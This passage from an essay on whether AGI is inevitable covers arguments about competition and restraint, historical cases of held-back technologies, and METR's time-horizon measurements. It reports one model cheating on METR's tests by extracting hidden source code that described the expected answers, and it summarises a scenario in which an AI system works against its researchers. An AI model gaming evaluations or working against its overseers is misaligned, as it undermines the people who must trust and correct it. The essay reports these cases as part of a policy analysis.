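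Ownership could also vary. Two countries could have the same technology even if everybody's pension fund owns the robots in one and five people own them in the other.

### From inevitable to desirable

The case that full automation is desirable takes up very little of the essay. Barnett and colleagues expect abundance, medical cures that would greatly extend people's lives, and perhaps an end to chronic pain. They say little about how any of this would reach people who no longer had jobs. (Mechanize has replied elsewhere to predictions that AI will cause human extinction.)

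*water above the ocean* sharply criticizes this part, though its writer accepts much of technological determinism. Growing rice, for example, requires people to organize irrigation together, while wheat suits family farms. Plowing rewards physical strength more than hoeing does, so women did less of the valuable work in societies that used plows, and those societies became more patriarchal. By the same reasoning, a government that doesn't need its citizens' labor has less reason to treat them well. Countries with abundant natural resources often have this problem already. So a determinist might well expect full automation to go badly.

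Drago quotes an article from earlier in 2025 in which Barnett himself guessed that human wages had about a one-in-three chance of falling below subsistence level within 20 years, and a two-in-three chance within 100. That guess is consistent with the essay, because people with low wages can still live well on investments or welfare payments. Mechanize has argued that they would, since rich countries already redistribute a great deal of income. But then whether automation is good for most people depends on what governments decide, which isn't determined by physics or the market.

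Drago also finds it strange to recruit people to bring about the inevitable. He compares Mechanize with Marx, who believed that revolution was a law of history and wrote a pamphlet to start one. These are consistent, since Chrysippus could have replied that the revolution would come about *because* of the pamphlet. But hurrying makes sense only if it matters when automation arrives. Barnett and colleagues clearly think it does, because earlier automation could bring cures to people who are alive today, so they can't treat the date as unimportant when somebody asks for more time to make AI safe.

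### Vinge, Bostrom and Dafoe on competition

The central idea of the essay is at least three decades old. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, predicted that people would create intelligence greater than their own within 30 years, and said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. Vinge, a computer scientist and science fiction writer, called this event the Singularity because he thought existing ways of predicting the future would stop working then. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, identify three mechanisms in his argument: technological progress keeps accelerating, machines design still better machines, and people compete for the advantages.

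Vinge and the founders of Mechanize agree almost exactly about competition. Vinge thought progress toward superhuman intelligence would continue even if every government were terrified of it, because anyone who banned it would ensure that someone else got it first. He also thought competition would defeat attempts to make it safe, because rules strict enough to make a machine safe would also make it less capable, and people would favor the more dangerous versions.

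Vinge thought the results could be "pretty bad", and he included human extinction among them. Even if the Singularity was inevitable, he thought people could still influence how it began. "We have the freedom to establish initial conditions", he wrote. He compared this to giving an avalanche its first push, but admitted that it might not be clear which push was the right one. He also took seriously the possibility that the Singularity would never happen. If single neurons do much more computing than most researchers believed, the computers of the day might be ten orders of magnitude short of a human brain.

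The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a more cautious version of the argument in 2009. As Fisher and Severini explain, he held that a radical transformation of humanity depends on current trends in technology continuing and on superintelligence being feasible. He thought both were likely but that nobody could guarantee either. Barnett and colleagues are certain of the outcome, which Bostrom thought only probable. Their examples from history don't justify that certainty, because a record of past inventions can at most make the next one likely.

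Allan Dafoe, who leads frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, published a theory of technological determinism in 2015, when he was an academic. He explained his view in a 2025 interview with the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours. People who reject determinism like to say that technology only opens a door. Dafoe agrees, but adds that military and economic competition forces us through it. Most groups can ignore a new technology until one group adopts it and gains an advantage. The others then have to adopt it too or lose their resources to that group, and eventually nearly everyone uses it, including people who never wanted to.

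This mechanism favors whatever helps a group compete, which may not be good for the people in it. Dafoe's example is the agricultural revolution. Evidence suggests that farming worsened the typical person's health and welfare for a long time, but it spread anyway. Barnett and colleagues rely on the same kind of competition to argue that full automation will come. If they are right, its arrival will not be evidence that people are better off with it.

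Dafoe is less fatalistic than this might suggest. Historians who study a technology up close find dead ends and rival designs; nobody knew in advance what the bicycle would look like. Over decades or centuries, the same history can look very regular. Moore's law, for example, describes steady exponential growth in the number of transistors that fit on a chip. Dafoe thinks these historians were right about the details but wrong to dismiss the larger patterns. He wants people to put their effort where it will have a lasting effect, not where competition will cancel it out. He also thinks a few individuals can make an enormous difference at critical moments, which is partly why he went to work at DeepMind.

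### A dispute about history

Fisher and Severini, political scientists at Georgetown University, argue that people who disagree about whether AGI will transform society disagree mostly about history and philosophy rather than technical facts. They say anyone with a view on the subject has to take a position on whether intelligence can exist outside biology, how far ahead it is reasonable to predict technology, and whether innovation will speed up, continue steadily or stall. They don't think science can prove any of the answers.

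The essay's history of the debate gives both sides reason for caution. In 1909 the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the growth of coal output and predicted that technological progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. The forecaster Theodore Modis, who believes that growth of this kind always levels off, fitted a curve to internet use in 2005 and expected it to settle at around 72% of the population, but in the United States it is now about 92%.

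The Mechanize essay fits Fisher and Severini's description well. It contains hardly any technical evidence about AI apart from the remark about NVIDIA's revenue. But Fisher and Severini go a little too far when they place the pace of innovation outside science. Researchers can measure whether AI systems are improving faster or slower than before, and the results should affect forecasts, even though no measurement can prove that a trend will continue.

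They also warn that if AGI does become inevitable, it will largely be because enough powerful competitors came to believe that it was. A simple game shows how such a belief could make itself true. Suppose two companies would each rather stop than race, provided the other stops too. Each gets 4 points if both stop and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. A company that thinks its rival will race with probability *q* can expect 4(1 − *q*) points from stopping and 3(1 − *q*) + 2*q* from racing, so racing is better whenever *q* is more than one-third.

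If each company thinks there is a 40% chance that the other will race, both will race, and each will feel that it was right. If each puts the chance at 20%, both will stop. The two cases differ only in what the companies believe about each other, so an essay that persuaded them that nobody would ever stop could start the race. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, by contrast, racing is the better choice whatever the rival does, so changing the companies' beliefs would not help. Which of these games AI developers are playing depends on how much a company would gain by racing alone.

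## Technologies that governments and scientists held back

Barnett and colleagues think that nobody can hold out for long against a technology with a unique and immediate advantage. One way to test this is to look for technologies that people had good reason to build or use but didn't. There are quite a few, but they vary widely in what people gave up, how long they held out, and whether anyone was really tempted.

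### Recombinant DNA and human cloning

In the early 1970s biologists learned to splice DNA from one organism into another, producing what they called recombinant DNA. Some worried about putting genes from a cancer-causing virus into bacteria that can live in the human gut. In July 1974 a committee led by the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off the most worrying experiments, and as far as anyone knows, they did.

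In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference center in California. They agreed that most recombinant DNA research could resume if laboratories matched their precautions to the danger. The riskier experiments would need sealed rooms and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside, and a few would stay off limits. The US National Institutes of Health issued similar guidelines in 1976, then loosened them over the following years as the feared accidents did not happen. By 1982 American regulators had approved human insulin made by bacteria.

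Asilomar is a famous case of restraint, but the scientists gave up very little. They delayed some experiments by seven months and accepted extra costs afterward. This is good evidence that researchers can stop together at short notice, but much weaker evidence that they would give up a valuable technology for good. Coordination was also easier because many of them depended on the same government agency for money.

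Restraint on human reproductive cloning has lasted longer. Dozens of countries banned it after Scottish researchers announced in 1997 that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly. The United Nations adopted a non-binding declaration against human cloning in 2005, though 34 countries voted against it. In 2018 researchers in Shanghai reported that they had cloned two monkeys, so the method can work in primates. Nobody has credibly claimed to have cloned a person.

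This restraint has lasted almost 30 years, but the temptation has been weak. Dolly was the only success in 277 attempts, and the Shanghai team put 79 embryos into 21 surrogate mothers to get two healthy monkeys. Infertile couples have safer ways to have children. Heninger (2023) notes in *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* that nobody has cloned the most effective soldiers, but a dictator who tried would have to wait 18 years for the clones to grow up. Heninger also mentions the one researcher, in China, who has genetically modified human beings. The authorities arrested him only after the children's births had become public.

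### Three cases worth billions of dollars

The *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, run by the research group AI Impacts, collects cases in which someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but passed it up because of downsides that would not have affected them directly. Heninger wrote the project's three finished case studies.

*Resisted Technological Temptation: Geoengineering* (Heninger, AI Impacts, 2023) is about cooling the planet by spraying fine particles into the stratosphere to reflect sunlight. No country does this, although Heninger estimates that it would cost $1–10 billion a year directly and bring benefits of $1–10 trillion a year by the middle of the century.

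Until 2006 a taboo discouraged scientists from even writing about geoengineering, and they published only one or two papers on it a year. Then Paul Crutzen, a Nobel Prize-winning atmospheric chemist, broke the taboo, and by 2009 the number had passed 50. Between 2010 and 2023 researchers tried to run two open-air experiments, but neither took place. Most climate scientists opposed geoengineering, which made it hard to get funding, and environmental groups campaigned against the experiments. Heninger thinks large countries won't use geoengineering until experiments have measured its effects and risks, so by blocking research its opponents have also blocked its use.

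This restraint is less impressive than the trillion-dollar figure makes it look, because most of the benefit would come decades from now and would be spread across the whole world. Heninger estimates that a large country acting alone would gain a net $10 billion or so a year, at most 1% of the global figure. That country could also expect other countries to blame it for droughts. He considers the risks of the method much smaller than those of unchecked warming, a view many climate scientists would dispute.

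Not everyone has held back, despite the taboo on geoengineering. In April 2022 a startup called Make Sunsets launched balloons filled with sulfur dioxide over Baja California, according to Noema's *Inside Silicon Valley's Grand Ambitions To Control Our Planet's Thermostat*, though a few balloons can't cool the planet. Carnegie Endowment's *Geoengineering* (2025) adds that people increasingly present the technology as an emergency remedy, now that global temperatures have spent months above the 1.5°C threshold.

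Some countries have held back nuclear power and others have not. France gets about 70% of its electricity from it. Italians voted against it in a referendum in 1987, a year after the Chernobyl disaster, and Italy had closed all four of its plants by 1990. A later government tried to bring it back, but 94% of voters rejected the plan in 2011. Germany decided that year to close its plants, after the Fukushima meltdowns in Japan, and shut the last of them in April 2023.

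The United States made nuclear power too expensive to build, though it never banned it. According to AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation: Nuclear Power* (2023), reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much, largely because regulators kept tightening the rules, sometimes during construction. Between 1978 and 2013, nobody in the country started building a reactor that was later finished.

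Heninger estimates that the United States would save $16 billion and prevent roughly 20,000 deaths a year if a fifth of its electricity came from nuclear plants instead of coal. The country uses about 4,000 terawatt-hours a year, so a fifth is 800 terawatt-hours, or 800 million megawatt-hours. The savings figure assumes that under better rules nuclear power would be $20 per megawatt-hour cheaper than coal. The deaths figure is based on coal causing about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour, mainly through air pollution.

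These figures depend heavily on the comparison with coal. If nuclear power replaced natural gas, it would save hardly any money and about a tenth as many lives. The $20 advantage also assumes that American companies could build reactors far more cheaply than they do, perhaps at South Korean costs, which are about a quarter of American ones. And Noahpinion's *Let go of the nuclear retrofuture* argues that solar power and batteries have improved so much since 1980 that nuclear power now has only a niche role. Still, Germany knowingly accepted large losses. Heninger cites a study which found that closing half the country's reactors led to $3.4 billion a year in operating costs and climate damage, plus 1,100 deaths from air pollution, and brought only $0.2 billion a year in benefits.

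This restraint may be ending in the United States, partly because of AI. AI Now Institute's *Reject the Expansion of the Nuclear Industry* argues that the current nuclear revival almost exclusively serves AI companies' demand for power.

Heninger's third case concerns human challenge trials, in which researchers give volunteers a vaccine and then deliberately infect them. In an ordinary trial, researchers have to wait for people to catch the disease naturally. After several scandals over unethical research, the US Congress passed a law in 1974 that created institutional review boards, which decide whether medical studies may go ahead. The boards didn't end challenge trials, and researchers ran at least 60 between 1970 and 2018. But during the COVID-19 pandemic, although 38,000 people volunteered for a challenge trial, nobody ran one until regulators had approved several vaccines. *U.K. drug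 trial will deliberately expose young people to coronavirus* (Kahn, 2020) reported that Britain had committed about $44 million to such a trial in October 2020.

AI Impacts' *Vaccine challenge trials* (2023) estimates that faster trials could have made vaccines available two months earlier. The pandemic cost the United States $10–22 trillion and killed 1.1–1.4 million people there over 25 months, so two months' share is $0.8–1.8 trillion and about 100,000 deaths. Heninger's other method, which compares monthly deaths before and after the vaccines, gives only 20,000 deaths. He thinks both are underestimates.

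The two-month saving is also doubtful. According to Heninger, preparing a challenge trial takes at least eight months and usually 12 to 18. Researchers who began in January 2020, when scientists first published the virus's genome, would have been ready in September at the earliest and finished in November, when the ordinary trials produced their results. Saving two months would have required much faster preparation. Prindle Institute's *Medical Challenge Trials* cites a different study that estimates the saving at one to eight months.

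According to Heninger, review boards are so cautious because people blame them if a volunteer dies in a trial they approved, but not if thousands of people die because they delayed a vaccine. The boards also get none of the profits. Pfizer or Moderna could probably have earned billions of dollars more by finishing two months earlier, but they didn't decide what was ethical.

In AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, Heninger's colleague Rick Korzekwa drew general lessons from all three cases. His biggest doubt is whether any particular person or organization was tempted. For example, cleaner air from nuclear power is worth a lot to the public, but a power company can't charge for it. He concludes that the temptation could have been closer to $10 billion than to $1 trillion.

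### Nuclear weapons

Both sides of the argument about AI cite nuclear weapons. Those who think restraint is hopeless point out that the United States built the bomb, that its rivals followed, and that thousands of warheads still exist. Those who think restraint can work point out that few countries have nuclear weapons.

On March 21, 1963, when four countries had nuclear weapons, President John F. Kennedy told reporters that he was "haunted by the feeling" that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975. Kennedy (1963), in *The President's News Conference*, added that a president in the 1970s might face as many as 25. By the end of 1975, China and India had also tested nuclear devices, and Israel had probably built weapons without announcing them. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, India, Pakistan, North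 Korea and Israel.

Kennedy's forecast, which people often describe as wrong, was conditional. He expected ten nuclear powers "unless we are successful" in negotiating limits on nuclear tests. Less than five months later, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning all tests except those underground. The actual number may have been lower because of that treaty and the agreements that followed it, or because Kennedy overestimated how many countries wanted the bomb.

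The number of countries that began pursuing nuclear weapons and then stopped is better evidence. In Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, counts about 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programs that states undertook or considered. Ten states have built nuclear weapons, including South Africa, which made six bombs and then dismantled them. If each program belonged to a different state, 21 to 28 states, or roughly 70%, stopped before building a bomb. Some of these programs never got much further than a committee, so the figure overstates how many countries came close to building one.

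Governments used four main means to limit the number of countries with nuclear weapons. One was the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970. It lets the five countries that had tested a weapon before 1967 keep theirs for the time being, in exchange for a promise to work toward disarmament. Every other member promises never to acquire nuclear weapons and gets access to civilian nuclear technology. Many governments didn't want the bomb for its own sake but feared that a neighbor would get it. Like the two companies that would each rather stop than race if the other stopped too, these governments were willing to go without the bomb if their neighbors did, and the treaty gave them reason to expect that their neighbors would.

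The treaty relies on inspection because a promise does little to reassure a neighboring country that can't check it. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) keeps accounts of each country's nuclear material, installs cameras and seals, and sends inspectors to compare the accounts with what is there. Brazil and Argentina, which had competing nuclear programs, also set up a joint agency in 1991 to inspect each other.

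Nuclear bombs need rare materials, which gives inspectors something to look for. Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the kind that sustains a chain reaction. Fuel for most power reactors contains 3–5%, and weapons usually contain around 90%. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched form as enough that it can't rule out a bomb. Getting that much requires at least 25 ÷ 0.007, or about 3,600 kilograms, of natural uranium, and in practice considerably more. Enriching uranium usually takes a large plant full of centrifuges, and the main supplier countries have restricted exports of the equipment since the 1970s.

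American protection also limited the spread of nuclear weapons, because a country that trusts the United States to defend it has less need of its own bomb. South Korea and Taiwan both worked on nuclear weapons in the 1970s and stopped under American pressure, which was effective largely because they depended on that protection.

All four means have failed at times. India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty. North Korea joined, left in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Iraq ran a secret program while inspectors were visiting its declared sites. Ukraine gave up the Soviet warheads on its territory in the 1990s in return for assurances from Russia and other countries about its borders, and Russia later invaded it. The treaty also didn't stop the United States and the Soviet Union from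 building up arsenals that peaked at about 70,000 warheads in the 1980s.

The system for controlling nuclear weapons is now in poor shape. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026, according to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026). In May, a conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty's 191 members ended without agreement for the third time in a row. Goodman blames a deadlock over Iran in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (2026). The United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and Iran had still not let inspectors into them when the conference ended, according to AP's *Conference at UN to review nuclear nonproliferation treaty fails to reach agreement* (2026). Bombing a nuclear program can delay it, but can also make it harder to find out what is left.

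SIPRI (2026), the yearbook of a Stockholm institute that tracks the world's weapons, adds that American promises to defend allies are losing credibility. If so, more of those allies may want their own nuclear weapons. The world had about 12,187 warheads in January 2026, far fewer than at the peak, but Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimate in *World nuclear forces* that the number available for use rose by about 130 in a year. Even so, no new country has tested a nuclear weapon since North Korea first did twenty years ago.

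The number of nuclear states doesn't show how much the treaty achieved, because the countries that sign are likely to be the ones that wanted the bomb least. But South Korea and Taiwan did want it, and outside pressure changed what they did.

### Stopping an invention and stopping its spread

Heninger takes a different lesson from the nuclear case, that it's easier to prevent an invention than its spread. Inventors need skilled colleagues, money, the prospect of profit and a society that encourages new ideas. Most innovation in an industry happens in one or a few cities, and when regulation destroys such a cluster, it usually doesn't reappear in another country. Copying is much easier, because the designs already exist and everybody can see the benefits.

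As evidence, Heninger says that only the United States and France developed nuclear weapons independently, and that India, Pakistan and North Korea have capabilities like those of the superpowers in the 1940s and 1950s. He also notes that the most powerful bomb ever was exploded in 1961, and thinks test bans probably helped to stop bombs getting bigger. This last example is less persuasive, because missiles became so accurate that armies had little use for bigger bombs.

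If he is right, the nuclear record is more encouraging for AI than it looks. Governments started trying to control the bomb only after it existed, which he considers harder than preventing a technology from being built, and they still kept most countries from getting one. Preventing superintelligence is the easier task as long as nobody has built it. After that, the nuclear precedent is less encouraging, because a stolen AI model is much easier to copy than a bomb.

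Biological weapons show that a treaty can fail to hold back a technology. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 convention against them but kept developing them in secret on a huge scale. The convention had no inspectors, and a laboratory that makes weapons can look much like one that makes vaccines.

### Four conditions that affect restraint

Restraint should be easier when people have a good substitute, when the technology takes a long time to pay off, when only a few actors can build it, and when cheating is easy to detect. Here is how the cases compare:

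| Technology | Substitute? | Quick advantage? | Who could build or use it? | Easy to detect? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Few | No | Dozens of laboratories at first | No | Seven-month pause, then regulated use |
| Human cloning | Yes, for most parents | No | Many laboratories | Not before birth | No credible case |
| Geoengineering | Yes, but costlier | Within months or years | Large countries | Yes, at full scale | No large-scale use |
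| Nuclear power | Yes | No | Dozens of countries | Yes | Some countries gave it up |
| Challenge trials | Yes, but slower | Yes | Vaccine companies and researchers | Yes | Rare, and late for COVID-19 |
| Nuclear weapons | An ally's protection | Yes, once built | A few dozen countries | Usually | Nine states have them |
| Biological weapons | Other weapons | Uncertain | Many countries | No | Taboo on use, secret programs |

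Substitutes seem to matter most, much as Barnett and colleagues said of nuclear power. Vaccine companies could fall back on ordinary trials. Among countries that considered nuclear weapons, Pakistan and Israel had no ally formally committed to defend them with its own, and both built them. But a substitute isn't always enough, since Britain and France built nuclear weapons despite having American protection.

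Challenge trials are the best counterexample to the idea that nobody can resist a quick advantage. A vaccine two months earlier would have been worth a great deal of money, but ethics boards and regulators could block the trials and had nothing to gain from approving them.

The table supports only limited conclusions, because four yes-or-no conditions can combine in 16 ways and it has only seven cases, most of which need a qualification somewhere. The conditions are useful for asking what would make restraint on AI easier or harder, but they can't give the probability that it would work.

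### How frontier AI compares

AGI has substitutes for some purposes. A hospital that wants help reading X-rays can use a narrow AI system, and a government that fears falling behind might settle for a guaranteed share in what others develop, much like the access to civilian nuclear technology that the Non-Proliferation Treaty offers. But nothing else offers what frontier developers hope to get from AGI.

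AI's quick returns also make restraint harder. A nuclear weapons program costs money for years and earns nothing before it succeeds, whereas AI companies sell each model along the way. Maas thinks restraint has been easier in the past when a technology took a long time to develop and yielded no profitable products in the meantime, which isn't the case for AI. A commenter on Heninger's essay similarly objects that a company can train and release an AI system within a year and perhaps break even a few years later, so policymakers will find it harder to support strict regulation than they did with nuclear power. Heninger's reply to this sort of argument is that policymakers have only been told that AI will be enormously valuable, and they hear the same about many technologies. That was a better answer in 2023, before so many people were paying for AI.

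The number of actors is more favorable to restraint, because only a handful of companies develop frontier AI, nearly all of them in the United States and China. They depend on even fewer suppliers. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of the leading AI chips, including NVIDIA's. Governments that controlled those two companies' output could limit how much computing power anyone has. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, although it has changed the rules repeatedly and some chips have been smuggled in.

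But even a few actors may be too many for restraint to hold. Korzekwa points out that the risks of most past technologies grew with the amount people built, so two nuclear power plants were about twice as worrying as one. The nuclear weapons record counts as a success because the world has survived the nine weapons programs that did not stop short, but a single superintelligent system might endanger everyone. Suppose five developers could build one and each has a 70% chance of holding back, about the rate at which nuclear weapons programs stopped short. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all five hold back is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. Even if each has a 95% chance, it is only 77%.

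A big training run is fairly easy to detect, but a finished model is very hard to detect. A data center with 100,000 AI chips would draw 140 megawatts, about as much as 115,000 average American homes, if each chip used about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling. Satellites can photograph the buildings and the cooling equipment, and the power company knows who is buying the electricity. But nobody can see from outside what the chips are doing. Inspectors can measure whether uranium is suitable for a reactor or a bomb, but as Korzekwa notes, it may be difficult to tell a data center that is training an AI from one that is updating a search engine. Inspectors would need access to the machines, or to chips that reliably record how their owners use them.

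Better methods could also let people train the same model with fewer chips, which would make cheating easier to hide. Heninger expects such progress to slow dramatically during a long pause, because money and talented people would move to other industries. This seems plausible if everyone expects the pause to last, but less so if they expect it to end next year.

### How much the record can prove

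AI Impacts found its cases by brainstorming, asking people and searching the literature for examples of restraint. This is a sensible way to learn how restraint works, but it can't show how often it succeeds, because the search didn't count the cases where restraint failed. A researcher looking for technologies that people adopted despite serious objections could compile a much longer list.

Maas argues that the bias also runs the other way, and that people probably underestimate how often governments have held back. The hydrogen bomb is well known, but few people remember that the physicist Edward Teller planned a 10-gigaton weapon, about 670,000 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, and that it was never built. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all abandoned radiological weapons meant to scatter "death dust". Unbuilt technologies get little attention, and historians who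 come across one may assume that it would never have worked.

Maas's own list shows how hard it is to correct for this. It includes the flying shuttle, a weaving tool that nobody thought of for thousands of years, and English sawmills, which investors avoided because they wrongly believed Parliament had outlawed them. Nobody rejected either one out of concern about its risks. Maas acknowledges that people gave up some technologies because they thought them unworkable, too expensive or redundant, and that the real reason can be hard to determine. Concern about risk was clearly the motive in only a few cases.

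The nuclear weapons programs are better evidence because the count of 31 to 38 includes countries that succeeded as well as countries that stopped. A similar count for other dangerous technologies would help a great deal. It would require listing the technologies that experts of the time considered both feasible and valuable, without looking at what happened next, and then counting how many were built.

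The other problem is how long restraint can last. A rule devised by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gives a rough estimate for someone who knows only how long restraint has lasted without a break. If it has lasted *n* years, the chance that it lasts another *m* is (*n* + 1) / (*n* + *m* + 1). After two years, the chance of another 50 is 3/53, or about 6%. After 50 years, it is 51/101, or about 50%. Heninger says that most of the historical evidence is for global pauses of about 50 years, so he thinks it is relevant to a pause of 100 years but much less so to one of 1,000. He argues that any institution has to persuade each new generation that it is worth keeping if it is to last that long, and he doubts that a global police state would do this better than ordinary regulation.

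But restraint can sometimes be temporary. The biologists who stopped work in 1974 wanted time to agree on safety rules, which took seven months. A pause in AI development could likewise end once researchers had learned to control advanced systems. If they never did, the pause would have to last as long as anyone could build such systems.

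## The trend in what AI systems can do

The effect of a pause depends on how fast AI would improve without one. The best-known measure of that speed is the *time horizon*, the length of the tasks an AI model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long they take skilled humans. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). On a logarithmic chart, the results since 2019 lie close to a straight line, which many people treat as a timetable for future progress.

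### How METR measures a time horizon

METR uses 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, it pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For the rest it relies on estimates. An AI model then gets six tries at each task, and METR fits an S-shaped logistic curve that predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of the task's length:

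P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

Here *t* is how long the task takes a person, and *b* measures how sharply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, this chance is 1/2, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. If *b* is 1, the model succeeds 80% of the time on tasks a quarter as long as *h*, and 20% of the time on tasks four times as long as *h*.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take a person, and the AI is usually several times faster. It doesn't mean that the AI can do anything a person can do in two hours, because METR chooses self-contained tasks that a computer can score, and the people it times are new to the project, as a freelancer would be. Success also varies among tasks of similar length. When METR put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, the model always succeeded on about a third of the tasks near that length and always failed on another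 third.

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that mistakes in the tasks rarely have consequences, that the tasks never involve working with anyone else, and that METR timed a small and biased sample of people. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus argues that a 50% success rate is a low standard, because software that fails half the time is not much use.

These objections are stronger against the level of the curve than against its slope. If real work is always ten times as hard for AI as METR's tasks, the horizon on real work is a tenth as long but doubles just as often. The slope would be misleading only if that gap were growing. At one doubling every four months, the horizon on real work would reach today's horizon on METR's tasks in about 13 months.

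### The readings so far

METR (2026) published new estimates in January for models up to Claude Opus 4.5. The table adds two later ones.

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32–106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
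| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5–66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 (tested) | At least 16 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

GPT-5's figure rose by more than half between the two versions of the test, mostly because METR changed the tasks. In March 2026 METR also corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curves. The correction lowered recent models' figures by up to 20%, so the January values for the newest models are somewhat too high.

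METR warns that its tasks can't reliably measure anything above 16 hours. Only five of the 228 tasks are that long, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more.

In June 2026 METR had a different problem measuring GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same setup. For example, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer (METR, 2026). Its estimated time horizon is 11.3 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treats the cheating, and METR trusts neither estimate. They differ by a factor of about 24, which equals about a year and a half of progress if the horizon doubles every four months.

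METR responded in November with a harder test. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities are still growing exponentially, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review article.

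### Small differences in slope

From 2019 to 2025 the time horizon doubled about every 196 days. METR's estimate of the doubling time falls to 131 days if the trend line starts in 2023, and to 89 days if it starts in 2024. Newsroom America puts it at four months. Growth has almost certainly sped up, but nobody knows by how much. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026), Lee points out that the interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon runs from 5 to 66 hours, so the most recent acceleration might be a statistical artifact.

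Suppose the horizon was 16 hours in March 2026. After 21 months, in December 2027, it would be 16 × 2^(21/*d*) hours, where *d* is the doubling time in months:

| Doubling time | Doublings | Horizon in December 2027 | In 40-hour weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3 | About 130 hours | 3 |
| 4 months | 5.25 | About 610 hours | 15 |
| 89 days | 7.2 | About 2,300 hours | 58 |

An AI with the shortest of these horizons could complete half of the programming projects that take a person three weeks, and one with the longest could complete half of those that take more than a year. All three forecasts extend a straight line, and two of the slopes come from the same measurements with different starting dates.

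Growth might not stay exponential, either. METR found that an exponential fitted its data up to March 2025 much better than a linear or hyperbolic curve, and it has seen no sign of a slowdown. But growth that is going to level off looks exponential at first. If the horizon were going to level off at 1,000 hours, it would reach 31.5 hours after four months instead of 32, a difference too small for METR to detect. After three years it would be about 890 hours instead of 8,200.

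People who know the data well have also made forecasts that were too cautious. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), a METR researcher revisited the predictions she made in January for the whole of 2026. By February, she already thought those about software engineering were much too conservative.

### What keeps the curve going

METR's curve is good evidence for a forecast that assumes nobody changes course, but it provides very little evidence about what would happen if somebody did. Similarly, a marathon runner who has kept an even pace for 20 miles will probably keep it up for the next one, but that doesn't show that she can't stop.

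The curve rises because companies buy more chips, hire more researchers, find better training methods and use AI to help with all three. Companies have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on data centers and chips in the hope of keeping the curve rising, according to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, which compares the trend with Moore's law. Moore's law held for decades because chipmakers kept paying for the next generation of factories.

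Some of these causes will run into limits. If companies spend $700 billion a year on AI and double it annually, they will be spending more than the whole output of the American economy within six years. Growth in reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success, is also limited. A company that gives it 2% of its computing power can increase that share fivefold twice, to 10% and then 50%, without buying more chips, but a third such increase would require more computing power than the company has. *METR time horizons*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues for this reason that the current tenfold annual growth will probably slow in 2026 or 2027.

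Governments and companies could also slow the trend on purpose. If the horizon doubles every four months and all developers stop for two weeks, it will be about 8% shorter on any later date than it would have been. If they stop for a year, it will be one-eighth as long, so the 610 hours in the table becomes 76. This assumes that developers don't catch up afterward, which they might if chips and ideas accumulate during the pause. The training pauses of 2026 applied to one company at a time, so they had less effect.

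### How *AI 2027* compares with events

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, who had resigned from OpenAI the year before, published the scenario *AI 2027* with four co-authors. In it, a fictional American company called OpenBrain uses AI to automate its own research. In October 2027, researchers find evidence that OpenBrain's newest system is working against them, and a committee of company and government officials must decide whether to keep using it.

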